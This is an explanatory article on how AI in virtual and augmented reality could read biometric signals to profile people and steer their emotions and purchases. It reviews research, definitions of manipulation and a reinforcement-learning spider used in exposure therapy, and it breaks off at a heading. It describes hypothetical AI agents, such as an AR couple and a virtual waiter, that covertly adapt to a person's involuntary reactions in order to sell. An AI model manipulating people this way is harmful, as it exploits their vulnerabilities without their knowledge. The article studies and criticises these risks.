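# How AI in virtual and augmented reality can use biometric data to manipulate emotions and decisions

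## Immersive platforms, biometric data and what counts as manipulation

Extended reality (XR) is the collective name for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. A virtual reality (VR) headset replaces the wearer's view of their surroundings with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) keeps the real surroundings in view and adds virtual objects to them. Mixed reality usually means AR in which the virtual objects behave as part of the surroundings, so that a virtual book rests on a real desk instead of sinking through it.

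Virtual and augmented reality headsets have to track the wearer's head to redraw the scene as it turns, and many also track the eyes, hands and face. "Biometric data" here means any measurement of the body or its movement, from gaze to pulse, although many laws define the term more narrowly. The headset also controls much of what the wearer sees and hears. An AI system with access to both the data and these controls could detect a reaction, change the scene or the conversation, and repeat this until the wearer feels or chooses what the system's operator wants. Whether this works and when it counts as manipulation are separate questions.

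### What the devices sense and show

Louis Rosenberg, who worked on augmented reality in the early 1990s, distinguishes XR devices by whether they can fool the wearer's senses. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) separates smart glasses, which annotate a person's view, from "true" augmented reality, in which the brain places virtual and real objects in a single model of the surroundings. Psychologists call this distal attribution. A hiker who pushes a walking stick into mud, for example, feels soft ground at the far end of the stick, although the nerves that fire are in the body. The brain treats virtual objects the same way when sight, sound and touch agree, which matters much more than sharp pictures. In early laboratory work, a lag of as little as 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. Rosenberg counts the Apple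 Vision Pro and the Meta Quest 3 as the consumer headsets that finally achieve it.

For the 2025 Vision Pro, Apple lists four cameras that point at the eyes, six that track the surroundings, a laser range-finder, a depth-sensing camera, four motion sensors and six microphones, but no heart-rate sensor. The headset also recognises its owner by the iris. According to Samsung's *Change the reality of work*, the Galaxy XR also has four eye-tracking cameras and six microphones. Other models track less. According to a comparison table in *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026), the Quest 3 tracks hands but neither eyes nor face, Valve's Steam Frame tracks eyes only, and the coming Meta VR Glasses will track all three.

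Manufacturers include these sensors for ordinary reasons. Eye tracking lets a device draw fine detail only where the wearer is looking and the wearer select a menu item with a glance. Face tracking animates a person's likeness in a video call. These features produce data that software could use to guess the wearer's mood, although none of them requires such a guess.

Glasses are also gaining displays and sensors. UploadVR's *meta connect 2025 roundup* describes Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small fixed display that only the right eye can see and a wristband that senses finger gestures through the muscles. It could not place a believable virtual person in the wearer's surroundings, but it can talk to the wearer, and Meta promotes AI glasses on the ground that they let an assistant "see what you see, hear what you hear". Snap's SPECS, which have cameras, processors and colour displays in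 the frame itself, began to reach buyers on 3 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour* (2026), Snap rates continuous AR at nearly an hour per charge, so all-day augmentation on this hardware is still some way off.

Much of the research on emotion in XR relies on signals that a headset buyer would need extra equipment to record. It less often uses the eye and face data that the newest consumer devices collect. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (Lin, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on XR systems that turn body data into some representation of emotion. Heart rate and electroencephalography (EEG, the recording of brain activity through the scalp) each appeared 35 times, facial expression six times and pupil dilation twice.

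### From a signal to a feeling

An XR system uses biometric data to influence its wearer in three steps, which claims about XR often conflate. The device measures a signal, such as a pulse of 110 beats per minute. Software then infers a state from that signal, such as fear. Finally, the system acts on the inference, perhaps by changing what a character does next. Each step can fail while the others succeed. The software might wrongly infer fear from an accurate pulse reading, or infer it correctly but prompt a change that has no effect on the wearer.

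Emotion inference, the middle step, commonly relies on one of two models. Paul Ekman's model sorts emotions into six basic categories: fear, anger, joy, sadness, disgust and surprise. James Russell's model places every feeling on two scales, arousal (how activated a person is, from drowsy to frantic) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). Terror and delight, for example, are both high in arousal but have opposite valence.

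That difference limits what a single signal can reveal. As Lin and colleagues note, a raised heart rate may mean anxiety in a therapy session and excitement in a game. Skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats, likewise indicates arousal but not valence. Physical effort, such as swinging a virtual sword, also raises the heart rate. Unlike a fitness band, however, an XR system has a record of what it has just shown the wearer, and a jump in pulse is easier to interpret when it comes one second after a cliff edge appears.

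A program can also influence a user without first inferring their emotions. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It could learn that brightening one shelf after a certain pattern of eye movement tends to precede a purchase. It would not need to compute a label such as "anxious" or "tempted", so a search of its code for emotion labels would find nothing.

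### The closed loop and Rosenberg's argument

A thermostat shows how sensing and acting combine. The homeowner sets a goal, say 20 degrees. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, and a controller turns on the heater if it is below the goal. Then the thermometer measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next one. A billboard has no such loop, since it shows the same picture however drivers react.

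Some XR systems already respond to a user's body signals in a closed loop, and in many of them the user is in control. *Stressjam*, one of the games that Lin and colleagues reviewed, colours the player's virtual controllers blue for calm and orange for stress, and the player learns to move between the two states. In *HeartFortress*, the program is in control and adjusts the game to keep the player engaged. It slows enemies down when the player's heart rate climbs, and sends more enemies over a wider area when skin conductance suggests that arousal is fading.

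In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) describes the "AI Manipulation Problem" as a feedback loop like a thermostat's, with a person in place of the house and a sponsor's objective in place of the temperature setting. The controller is a conversational AI that exerts some influence, senses the person's reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg concedes that salespeople do this every day, but he expects software to perceive more than they can and to remember which appeals work on each customer. In *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion*, he argues that the danger lies in combining real-time surveillance with real-time influence on a single platform.

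The 2026 paper extends the loop from conversation to the user's surroundings. In its example, a man wearing AR glasses sits in a coffeehouse, and while he glances away the system adds a photorealistic couple chatting at a nearby table. The system tracks his gaze, his pupils and the beginnings of a smile until it detects that he is listening, and then has the couple discuss how much they like their new car. If his attention rises when they mention the engine, they go on to talk about performance, and if it falls when they mention the sound system, they change the subject. He believes he is overhearing strangers, but the system is using his involuntary reactions to choose what they say.

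The scenario is fiction, but it rests on premises that evidence can support or undermine:

1. Consumer devices can read a person's reactions accurately enough to be useful. Rosenberg expects systems to draw on faces, voices, pupils and facial blood flow, and to catch expressions too subtle for a human observer.
2. An AI system can change its talk or its scene during the encounter in response to those readings.
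3. The changes shift what the person feels, believes or buys, and shift it further than the same system could without the readings.
4. The system improves with repetition, because it records which approaches work on that individual.
5. The person does not realise that this is happening.

He adds a commercial condition: the risk grows if makers of AR devices adopt advertising as their business model.

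The argument depends mostly on the claim that biometric data makes an AI agent more persuasive, which is also the hardest claim to establish. A fluent chatbot may well persuade people without any sensors, so an experimenter has to compare an agent that responds to a person's real readings with an otherwise identical agent that receives none, or receives false ones. In his two papers, Rosenberg instead argues from engineering and from separate demonstrations of what AI can do. His example of strategic skill is DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, but that task is very different from selling somebody a car.

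The thermostat comparison also makes the task look easier than it is. Heat reliably warms a house, and a thermostat measures temperature, which is what the homeowner cares about. The coffeehouse system measures pupils and posture, but its sponsor cares about a purchase that may come weeks later. The system would have to use a proxy such as attention, and a man may listen closely to a conversation because he finds it ridiculous. It might become very good at holding his gaze without selling any cars. This does not refute Rosenberg, since advertisers have long paid for attention alone, but a change in a person's biometric readings does not prove that their choices have changed.

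### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Not all influence is wrong, so the argument must explain what would make this kind objectionable. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account for digital technology. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion removes options until only one rational choice remains. Both happen in the open, so someone robbed at gunpoint knows why he is handing over his wallet. A manipulated person does not know, and could not easily find out, what influenced him.

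On this account, deception is one form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also use true statements, temptation or guilt. Nudges are small changes to a setting that steer choices without forbidding any, and only some of them are manipulative. A nutrition label informs people and helps them reflect, whereas placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias that the diner does not notice. Susser and colleagues accept that the benefit may justify the placement, but they maintain that even well-meant manipulation does harm because it damages the process by which people reach their own decisions.

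Klenk and Hancock dispute that link in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, arguing that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to demonstrate it by experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree more widely about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, whereas Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for open appeals to reason, the sense it has here.

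An AI system may arrive at a manipulative tactic that no human intended, a problem that did not arise for the older definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore analyses manipulation along the dimensions of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive exists when changing a person would raise the system's reward. If a virtual shop assistant is rewarded for sales, and flustered customers buy more, it has an incentive to fluster them. A system with such an incentive will not necessarily act on it. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when its behaviour can be understood as planning towards an objective rather than as chance. Their definition does not imply consciousness, and they leave responsibility with the designers. Investigators have no agreed way to measure intent.

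Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion when the person knows but does not agree. They leave open what the person must know, which could be that a system is running at all, how it chooses its actions, or how its makers trained it. Asking people afterwards is unreliable because the question itself may prompt a yes.

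Harm is the most contested of the four. One test is whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted. To apply it, an investigator must decide what "better off" means and what would have happened otherwise. Calling every deliberate influence harmful avoids those decisions but creates a worse problem, because the definition would then cover a program that orders mathematics exercises to help a pupil learn. Such a program is meant to change the pupil's mind, and the pupil may have asked for that.

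### Three examples

Suppose a VR horror game reads the player's pulse and holds back its monster until the pulse has settled, so that the shock is stronger. The game uses biometric data to change the player's feelings without revealing its timing, but the player bought it to be frightened. Carroll and colleagues point out that a loose definition of manipulation can include any story that plays on the emotions, and it would include this game too. The player's consent to being measured is more doubtful. In the evaluation of *HeartFortress*, 90 per cent of participants perceived changes in the number of enemies and 70 per cent noticed changes in their speed, but a player can notice more enemies without guessing that sweat on the skin triggered them. Agreeing to be scared does not cover measurement by a sensor the buyer never learned of. If the game also offered extra lives for sale when the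 player was most panicked, it would be exploiting a vulnerability to influence a decision, which is manipulation on Susser's definition unless the player can see what the game is doing.

Lin and colleagues describe a real program like the therapist's, a truck-driving simulator for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. It uses the patient's heart rate to adjust the intensity of the exposure while a clinician supervises the difficulty. At any given moment it may be harsher than the horror game, since it is designed to cause distress in someone who already suffers from it. But the patient has come for treatment, and if the therapist has explained the method, the patient knows the goal and how the program uses their heart rate to pursue it, even if they don't notice every adjustment.

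Hiding the technique would change the assessment even if the aim stayed the same. Researchers have built XR systems that show people false readings of their own or a partner's body. In some experiments, they raised or lowered the displayed heart rate by 15 to 30 per cent to see how it affected perceived emotion. A therapist who secretly showed a patient a falsely slow pulse to calm them would be creating a false belief in order to influence the patient. Susser and colleagues would call that manipulation and then ask whether the benefit justified it.

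The virtual waiter comes from *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film that Rosenberg discusses. A family sits in a restaurant wearing AI glasses, and the husband, wife and son each see a different server, tailored to them. The server reads their facial expressions and uses them to sell each person more. If the diners take it for an ordinary waiter, the example meets every part of Susser's definition: somebody chose the goal, the diners cannot see the method, and the method exploits their individual weaknesses. It also shows why the size of the harm is a poor guide to whether something counts as manipulation, since the loss may be the price of a dessert. Rosenberg does not regard skilful upselling as a threat to society, but he worries about the same technique being used for propaganda.

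If the menu carried a notice saying "Your server is an AI and responds to your expression", diners would know more than before, but they still could not tell which moment of doubt prompted which compliment, or that the restaurant had set the server to maximise the bill. On Susser and colleagues' account, notice alone does not neutralise manipulation, because people would need to understand who is influencing them, by what strategy and why. Human waiters also read faces to earn tips, but diners can read a human waiter's face in return, whereas they learn nothing reliable from a face that software has composed for the occasion.

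The three examples use almost the same technology, so the presence of a sensor, or even of a complete loop, does little to show whether a system is manipulative. Four questions distinguish the cases. Did the system measure the user's body or behaviour during the encounter, or did it only have hardware that could have done so? Did it adapt what the user encountered in response to those measurements? Did the user feel or choose differently than they would have without the adaptation? And was the user unaware of the measuring, the adapting or the purpose behind them?

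## What headset data reveal about a person's traits and emotions

Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, built a virtual escape room whose puzzles also tested the player. Fifty volunteers, with students over-represented, wore one of three consumer headsets and spent 10 to 20 minutes solving puzzles to unlock a sequence of doors in a virtual office building. The game recorded their head and hand movements, voices, answers and equipment details. To check the game's estimates, the researchers then measured height and arm span with a tape, timed reactions on a desktop computer and asked about much of the rest in a questionnaire.

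Many of the puzzles exposed a trait by getting players to do something they would not otherwise have done. One puzzle got players to stretch out both arms, and the distance between the hand controllers gave their arm span. A small button that needed precise handling revealed which hand was dominant. Another puzzle looked harmless to most players, but nobody with red-green colour blindness could solve it. One room got players to squat, and the researchers classed anyone who dropped by less than a quarter of their height as having low fitness. Other puzzles contained items from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a standard screening test of memory, attention and language. Some rooms collected no data of interest and served to disguise the others.

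The game estimated height to within 7 centimetres for 94 per cent of players. It detected red-green colour blindness without error, distinguished fast from slow reaction times with 88 per cent accuracy and identified low fitness with 86 per cent accuracy. Machine-learning programs then combined these measurements to infer attributes that the game had not measured directly. They identified gender correctly for 98 per cent of players, partly from the voice, and estimated every player's age to within a year and a half. The researchers inferred more than 25 attributes. The players knew that the game was collecting personal data, but afterwards none could name more than three of the attributes.

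Some of these scores are less impressive than they seem. The game identified the dominant hand of 96 per cent of players, but 94 per cent had reported being right-handed, so a program that always answered "right" would have done almost as well. The game detected every disability that players had reported, but there were only four. The researchers also did some of the work by hand, such as registering the passwords that players spoke aloud. The game ran identically for everyone and was not designed to influence players. It did show that ordinary sensors can reveal more when a designer controls the scene, because the designer can create situations in which a trait will show.

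### Identification and profiling from ordinary play

Most games contain no such traps, but the movements they record can still be revealing. In *Beat Saber*, a VR rhythm game, players slice flying blocks in time to music with a sabre in each hand. In a 2023 study of 55,541 of its players, Nair and others, including Louis Rosenberg, trained a program that correctly identified players from their head and hand movements 94 per cent of the time.

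Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that this figure means little without the number of candidates. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than chance with two candidates, but far better than chance with 55,000, where a random guess would be right only about 0.0018 per cent of the time. Identification here means linking a recording to earlier recordings of the same person. It does not supply a name, but it is enough to follow somebody who has changed their username and avatar.

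In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 players of the same game through a public leaderboard that stores a motion recording with each score. They reduced the answers to 50 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a player was old or young, or rich or poor. For each question, they trained a program on some players and tested it on others. The program used only the position and rotation of the head and hands over the first 1,024 frames of a recording, which is 7 to 17 seconds of play at usual tracking rates. It classified up to 100 recordings per player and averaged the results. The researchers balanced the two answers in every test, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

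The program beat guessing on 41 of the 50 questions, compared with the two or three expected by chance. It was right about height for 87 per cent of players, age for 78 per cent, income for 69 per cent, mental disability for 63 per cent and political orientation for 58 per cent. For quantities such as height, the researchers usually left out people in the middle of the range, which made the task easier. They also warn that the program may have reached some answers indirectly. Marital status probably doesn't affect how a person swings a sabre, but the program could have inferred it from signs of age in the player's movements, because older people are more often married. An advertiser might not care whether an inference is indirect, but a correlation found among *Beat Saber* enthusiasts, over 80 per cent of whom were male in this survey, might not hold in other groups.

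The program could not detect colour blindness or physical fitness from ordinary play, scoring 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 100 and 86 per cent in the escape room experiment. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that a purpose-built scene can reveal traits that passive observation misses.

Later research has mostly focused on recognising people. Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on XR motion privacy, 100 of which had appeared since August 2022. Of the 62 that tried to extract personal information from motion data, 49 covered recognition, 7 covered mental or emotional states, and 3 covered behaviour, intentions or preferences. Only one used facial movement, although several of the newest headsets track the face. There is therefore plenty of evidence that motion reveals who somebody is, but far less on what it reveals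 about their feelings or wants, which matter more for manipulation.

Recent work has also tried to identify people under harder conditions. *Beat Saber* players all make similar movements, but *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) uses recordings of 71 people playing *Half-Life: Alyx*, an adventure game in which they walk, fight, reload weapons and solve puzzles. Each person played in two separate sessions, about 90 minutes in total. Recognising a player in a later session, as a company following a customer for months would have to do, is harder than matching two stretches of the same session, because practice, tiredness and a changed environment all alter how somebody moves.

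Profiling has expanded to more sensors and more kinds of app. For *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) collected three to four hours of data from each of 20 people as they used ten popular apps, including social spaces, flight simulators and archery games. A Meta Quest Pro recorded body motion, finger joints, facial expression and gaze. The researchers trained programs to predict 29 attributes from one-second slices of this data, and tested them on people whose data had not been used in training. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

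Body motion predicted gender with scores of 65 to 94, depending on the type of app, and fear of heights with scores of 59 to 81. Facial expression predicted stress with scores of 85 to 94. Gaze was the weakest source, and combining face and body data raised the scores for fear of heights and several other attributes. The programs inferred gender largely from standing height, and they did worse in flight simulators, where people sit down. Software could obscure a person's height by adding noise to the motion data.

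Jarin and colleagues consider the higher scores a serious risk, but their sample of 20 people is very small. Each of the five test rounds judged the programs on four people, and cutting the recordings into thousands of slices does not make the sample larger. The F1 score a program can get by guessing also depends on how common a trait is in the group. If 16 of the 20 had described themselves as stressed, a program that always answered "stressed" could have scored 89. The results make it plausible that everyday apps expose health and personality, but they do not establish how accurately a company could profile large numbers of strangers.

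Other researchers have inferred much more from gaze. *EyeSpy* (2026) summarises work that used eye movements to re-identify people and to infer demographic details and personality traits. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) adds sexual preference, body mass index, health and cognitive load (how hard somebody is thinking), and notes that such inferences depend on what the person is looking at. This may explain some of the gap, because an archery game does not show players pictures chosen to reveal whom they find attractive, though another app could.

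### How a program learns to recognise emotion

An emotion classifier is a program that sorts stretches of biometric data into named feelings. To train one, researchers need recordings of people whose feelings they know, so they usually place volunteers in scenes designed to frighten, anger or please them and record their bodies' responses. They cut the recordings into short windows and label each one with either the emotion the scene was meant to produce or the emotion the volunteer reported. Training adjusts the program's internal settings until its output matches the labels, and the researchers then test it on windows not used in training.

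In *Emotion-Aware Virtual Reality Through Multimodal ECG and Postural Fusion*, Benavides, Carrión-Toro and colleagues (2026) built four scenes to evoke fear, anger, joy and a neutral state. In the fear scene, participants searched a dark, cramped place for keys while a torch ran down and a creature hunted them. In the anger scene, they pushed a ball along a course with tools that sometimes malfunctioned, and the ball went back to a checkpoint when it escaped. In the joy scene, they played fetch with a virtual dog. The neutral scene was a quiet space station. Twenty healthy adults aged 20 to 32 completed all four scenes, after two others had dropped out with motion sickness.

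The researchers in that study recorded the heart's electrical activity with electrodes on the wrists and chest, and tracked posture with an external camera. The Quest 3 headset displayed the scenes but supplied neither signal. The researchers tested the program on each participant after training it only on other participants. It labelled an average of 79 per cent of three-second windows correctly, ranging from 57 per cent for one participant to 93 per cent for another.

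The "neutral" label applied to 81 per cent of the windows, because players spend most of a horror game walking about without being attacked. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 81 per cent, slightly more than the classifier did, without ever detecting an emotion. Averaging the success rates of the four classes avoids this problem. On that measure, the always-neutral program scores 25 per cent, the same as random guessing, and the classifier scores 81 per cent, so the classifier did pick up real differences between the conditions.

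The imbalance matters more to anyone who wants to act on the program's classifications. The program misclassified only 6 per cent of neutral windows as joy, but there were 18,552 neutral windows, so it produced about 1,090 false reports of joy and about 610 true ones. Its "joy" labels were correct 35 per cent of the time, and its "fear" labels 45 per cent. Even a fairly good classifier will have this problem when it monitors for a rare state over many hours.

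Qu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing emotion recognition in virtual reality*, report higher accuracy on what looks like a harder task. Their 38 participants watched ten VR videos, including a roller coaster, a beach and a Second World War battlefield, while a Quest Pro tracked their eyes and a finger sensor measured skin conductance. After each video, participants rated their pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt). The researchers sorted these ratings into eight classes, one for each combination of high and low. Their program identified the correct class 89 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and always naming the most common class 18 per cent.

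However, the test itself was probably easier. Qu and colleagues say they randomly assigned four-fifths of their 366 recordings to training and one-fifth to testing, but do not mention keeping each person's recordings together. Since each participant contributed nearly ten, a random division would put almost everybody in both groups, so the program would have been tested mostly on people whose other recordings it had trained on.

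An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose fear raises everyone's pulse by about 20 beats per minute, but resting pulses vary from person to person. The training data cover two people, Ana, whose pulse is 60 when she is calm and 80 when she is frightened, and Ben, whose pulse is 86 when he is calm and 106 when he is frightened. The program gives each new reading the label of the closest reading in the training data.

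| Person and pulse | Closest training reading | Program's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 62 | Ana calm, 60 | Calm | Calm |
| Ana, 79 | Ana frightened, 80 | Frightened | Frightened |
| Ben, 87 | Ben calm, 86 | Calm | Calm |
| Ben, 104 | Ben frightened, 106 | Frightened | Frightened |
| Carla, 78 | Ana frightened, 80 | Frightened | Calm |
| Carla, 98 | Ben frightened, 106 | Frightened | Frightened |
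| Dev, 66 | Ana calm, 60 | Calm | Calm |
| Dev, 86 | Ben calm, 86 | Calm | Frightened |

The program classifies all four new readings from Ana and Ben correctly, but only two of the four from Carla and Dev, who were not in its training data. That is no better than chance, because the program has learned only how fear appears in Ana's and Ben's readings. Measuring each person's resting pulse first and using only the rise above it would fix the problem in this example. Qu and colleagues did correct for each person's baseline, which should reduce the problem, but people also differ in how strongly they react and in how they move their eyes.

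High accuracy on familiar people is relevant to commercial devices because a headset usually has one owner, and after some weeks its software could hold a long record of that owner's reactions. To learn from that record, the software would still need information about how the owner felt at some of those moments, and few people fill in a questionnaire after every scene.

da Silva Junior, da Silva and colleagues, in *Towards Emotion-Aware VR*, leave the same uncertainty. They reused VREED, a public collection of recordings from 34 volunteers who had watched immersive videos, and sorted the recordings into the four combinations of high and low arousal and valence. Their best program scored 87 per cent on 188 test samples, equally divided among the classes, so chance was 25 per cent. They do not say whether the people in the test also appeared in training. Eye movements were the most informative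 signal, ahead of heart activity and skin conductance. This contrasts with the poor showing of gaze in *VR ProfiLens*, although the tasks were different: one program was estimating reactions to a video, the other lasting facts about a person.

Of the three emotion studies, only the one by Benavides and colleagues clearly tested its program on people whose data it had not been trained on, and it reported the lowest overall accuracy. The studies also differ in sensors, scenes and classes, so the testing method may not explain the whole gap. But for a company that wants to read a customer's emotions on first use, 57 to 93 per cent, measured in a laboratory with electrodes attached, is a better guide than 89 per cent.

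### The dispute over reading emotion from the body

A more basic problem is that one bodily signal fits several emotions, even when the sensor is precise and the program has earlier data from the same user. On nine-point scales, viewers of the videos chosen by Qu and colleagues gave the roller coaster 8.2 for arousal and 6.8 for pleasure, and the battlefield 7.6 for arousal and 2.4 for pleasure. A measure of arousal alone would not distinguish the pleasant video from the unpleasant one.

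An emotion may also leave little trace in the body. Benavides and colleagues' program misclassified 17 per cent of joyful windows as neutral. They explain that throwing a ball for a virtual dog is pleasant but calm, so the heart stays close to its resting rhythm. Pupil size could help, since some researchers have linked dilation to pleasant feelings and constriction to unpleasant ones, but pupils also respond to the brightness of the picture and widen with mental effort.

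People who build these systems reply that no sensible design relies on one signal. If a player's pulse jumps while the hand controllers have barely moved, exertion is an unlikely cause, and a record of what the headset just displayed narrows the possible causes further. The system may not need to identify a single emotion. To determine whether a game should slow down, it only has to distinguish a player who finds the game too intense from one who finds it not intense enough.

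Combining signals improved measured accuracy, but unevenly. In Qu and colleagues' study, skin conductance alone gave 82 per cent accuracy and eye tracking alone gave 85 per cent, while the two together gave 89 per cent. Benavides and colleagues, who tested their system on people excluded from its training data, got 77 per cent from the heart signal alone, 70 per cent from posture alone and 79 per cent from both. Adding a camera that tracked the whole upper body improved on the heart signal by less than two percentage points.

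Context helps more, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A program that has just shown the user a monster can predict fear without any sensor data. Benavides and colleagues used a different scene for each emotion, so their classifier may partly have learned to distinguish the movements of fleeing from those of pushing a ball. They acknowledge this, and describe their result as recognition of conditions tied to particular scenes instead of emotions in general.

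This weakness matters particularly for claims about manipulation. An operator already knows which scene it is showing. It would gain from biometric data by learning how a particular person's reaction differs from other people's, for instance that the monster bores them. A study that takes its labels from the scene cannot test for that, because it labels the bored player's windows "fear" like everyone else's and counts the program as correct when it outputs the same label. Labels based on people's own ratings, like those of Qu and colleagues, are better. But if most viewers felt much the same about each video, a program could still score well by recognising the video from their eye movements. A stricter test would show everyone the same scene and check whether the program could identify who had enjoyed it.

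The technology can be useful even if this debate remains unsettled. The objection shows that a headset can't simply look up an emotion in a table of pulse rates, but a system could still be right often enough for its guesses to be profitable. How often it must be right depends on how the guesses are used.

### Choosing a target and choosing a moment

An operator could use people's traits to decide whom to approach and with what, and their states to decide when. Traits such as age, income, colour blindness and fear of heights change slowly or not at all, while states such as fear, boredom and mental overload last for seconds or minutes. Jarin and colleagues describe an advertiser who learns that a user fears heights and stages a virtual fall from a building. The advertiser could choose this user from the phobia alone, but would also need a reading of the user's present state to start the fall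 when they were already tense.

"Stress" can refer to a trait or a momentary emotion. In *VR ProfiLens*, it is an answer that each participant gave in a survey. A program that predicts this answer from a second of facial movement is estimating whether somebody describes themselves as stressed, not whether they were stressed during that second. A high score for predicting the trait is therefore no evidence that the program could detect when someone is stressed.

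Traits are also easier to infer than momentary states, because an operator can collect data on them over time. In the *Beat Saber* survey, the program judged income correctly from 55 per cent of single recordings, hardly better than a coin toss, but for 69 per cent of players when it averaged up to 100 recordings of each. For height, the figure rose from 77 to 87 per cent. Identification makes this long-term collection practical, since it lets a company add today's session to a profile it began months ago, perhaps in a different app. A system can't average a momentary state such as fear in the same way, because the state may end before the system has collected enough data.

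Mistakes also have different consequences for inferring traits and for timing messages. Suppose half of a population leans each way politically, and a campaign uses a program with the 58 per cent accuracy of the *Beat Saber* study to pick 1,000 people who lean its way. About 580 of those picked will actually do so, compared with about 500 if the campaign had chosen at random. The program is unreliable for any one person, but the extra 80 would be useful to a campaign that sends millions of messages. If a sender had used the classifier of Benavides and colleagues to time messages for frightened players, more than half of the messages would have arrived outside a fear window. This may hardly matter for a cheap advertisement, but it matters a good deal if the message makes sense only to a frightened person, or if a run of badly timed messages would lead the user to notice the monitoring.

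A system that only aims to make a person more or less aroused doesn't need an emotion classifier. A rise or fall in skin conductance shows whether the system's last change worked, and researchers have used that signal to control a virtual spider.

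## A virtual spider adjusted by a learning algorithm to raise fear

Exposure therapy treats a phobia by gradually and repeatedly exposing the patient to what they fear until the fear weakens. In VR, the therapist needs scenes that frighten the patient enough to be useful without overwhelming them. For spider phobia, that usually means choosing the spiders by hand for each patient, which takes time and technical skill. *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) describes a program that automates this choice. The therapist sets a target level of anxiety, and the program runs in a closed loop, altering a virtual spider until the patient's anxiety, as measured by skin conductance, reaches that level.

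### How the program chooses a spider

The spider has six attributes, which the researchers took from an earlier survey of 194 people who feared spiders.

| Attribute | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Standing | Walking | Jumping |
| Amount of movement | Slight | Moderate | Too much |
| Closeness | Far away | In the middle | Very close |
| Size | Small | Medium | Large |
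| Hair | None | – | Hairy |
| Colour | Grey | Red | Black |

The spider has five attributes with three possible values and one with two, which gives 3⁵ × 2 = 486 possible spiders. Every 20 seconds the program moves one attribute up or down by one step, so a small spider can become medium but cannot go directly to large. The researchers imposed this limit partly to protect the volunteers from sudden shocks.

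A sensor on the left palm measures skin conductance in microsiemens. The person first spends two minutes in a calm landscape of mountains and rivers, and their lowest reading there becomes 0 on an anxiety scale. The top of the scale, 10, is 20 microsiemens for everyone, about as high as skin conductance normally goes. Someone whose lowest reading was 2 microsiemens would score 5 at 11 microsiemens. The researchers call this score an anxiety level, although the sensor responds only to sweat.

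The program then turns the level into a reward, using a formula that Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger published in *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning (EDPCGRL)* (2021). On a scale of 0 to 10 it works out as:

g = e^(−(x − t)² / 50)

reward = 2 × (g − g₀) / (1 − g₀) − 1

Here x is the measured level, t is the target, and g₀ is the value of g at the end of the scale farther from the target. The first line is a bell curve that equals 1 at the target and falls on either side. The second stretches the curve so that rewards run from −1 to 1. With a target of 7, the reward is −1 at level 0, 0.47 at level 4, 0.94 at level 6 and 1 at level 7.

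The reward falls above the target, but at level 10 it is still 0.47. The formula therefore penalizes the highest anxiety on the scale no more than anxiety three points below the target. The researchers addressed the danger of extreme anxiety separately, by making the program stop if anyone reached the maximum.

To decide what to change next, the program uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 486 spiders and an entry for each change it could make to that spider. The entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much reward will follow if the program makes that change and chooses well afterwards. The program usually picks the change with the highest Q-value, but 5 per cent of the time it picks at random, so that it sometimes tries something new. After each change it corrects the entry it has just used. The textbook formula is:

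new Q = old Q + a × (r + d × M − old Q)

Here, r is the reward just received, and M is the highest Q-value in the new spider's row. The learning rate, a, sets how far a single result shifts the estimate, and the discount, d, sets the weight given to later rewards.

The numbers in the following step are invented, apart from the rewards, which come from the formula above. Suppose the target is 7 and a volunteer is at level 4. The program makes the spider move more, and the level rises to 6, which earns 0.94. Let the old Q-value be 0.20, the highest Q-value in the new row 0.40, the learning rate 0.5 and the discount 0.9. Then:

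new Q = 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.94 + 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.20) = 0.20 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.75

If the program had added hair instead and the level had stayed at 4, the reward would have been 0.47 and the same calculation would have given about 0.52. The next time the program shows this volunteer that first spider, it will rate extra movement above extra hair.

### The experiment with 22 volunteers

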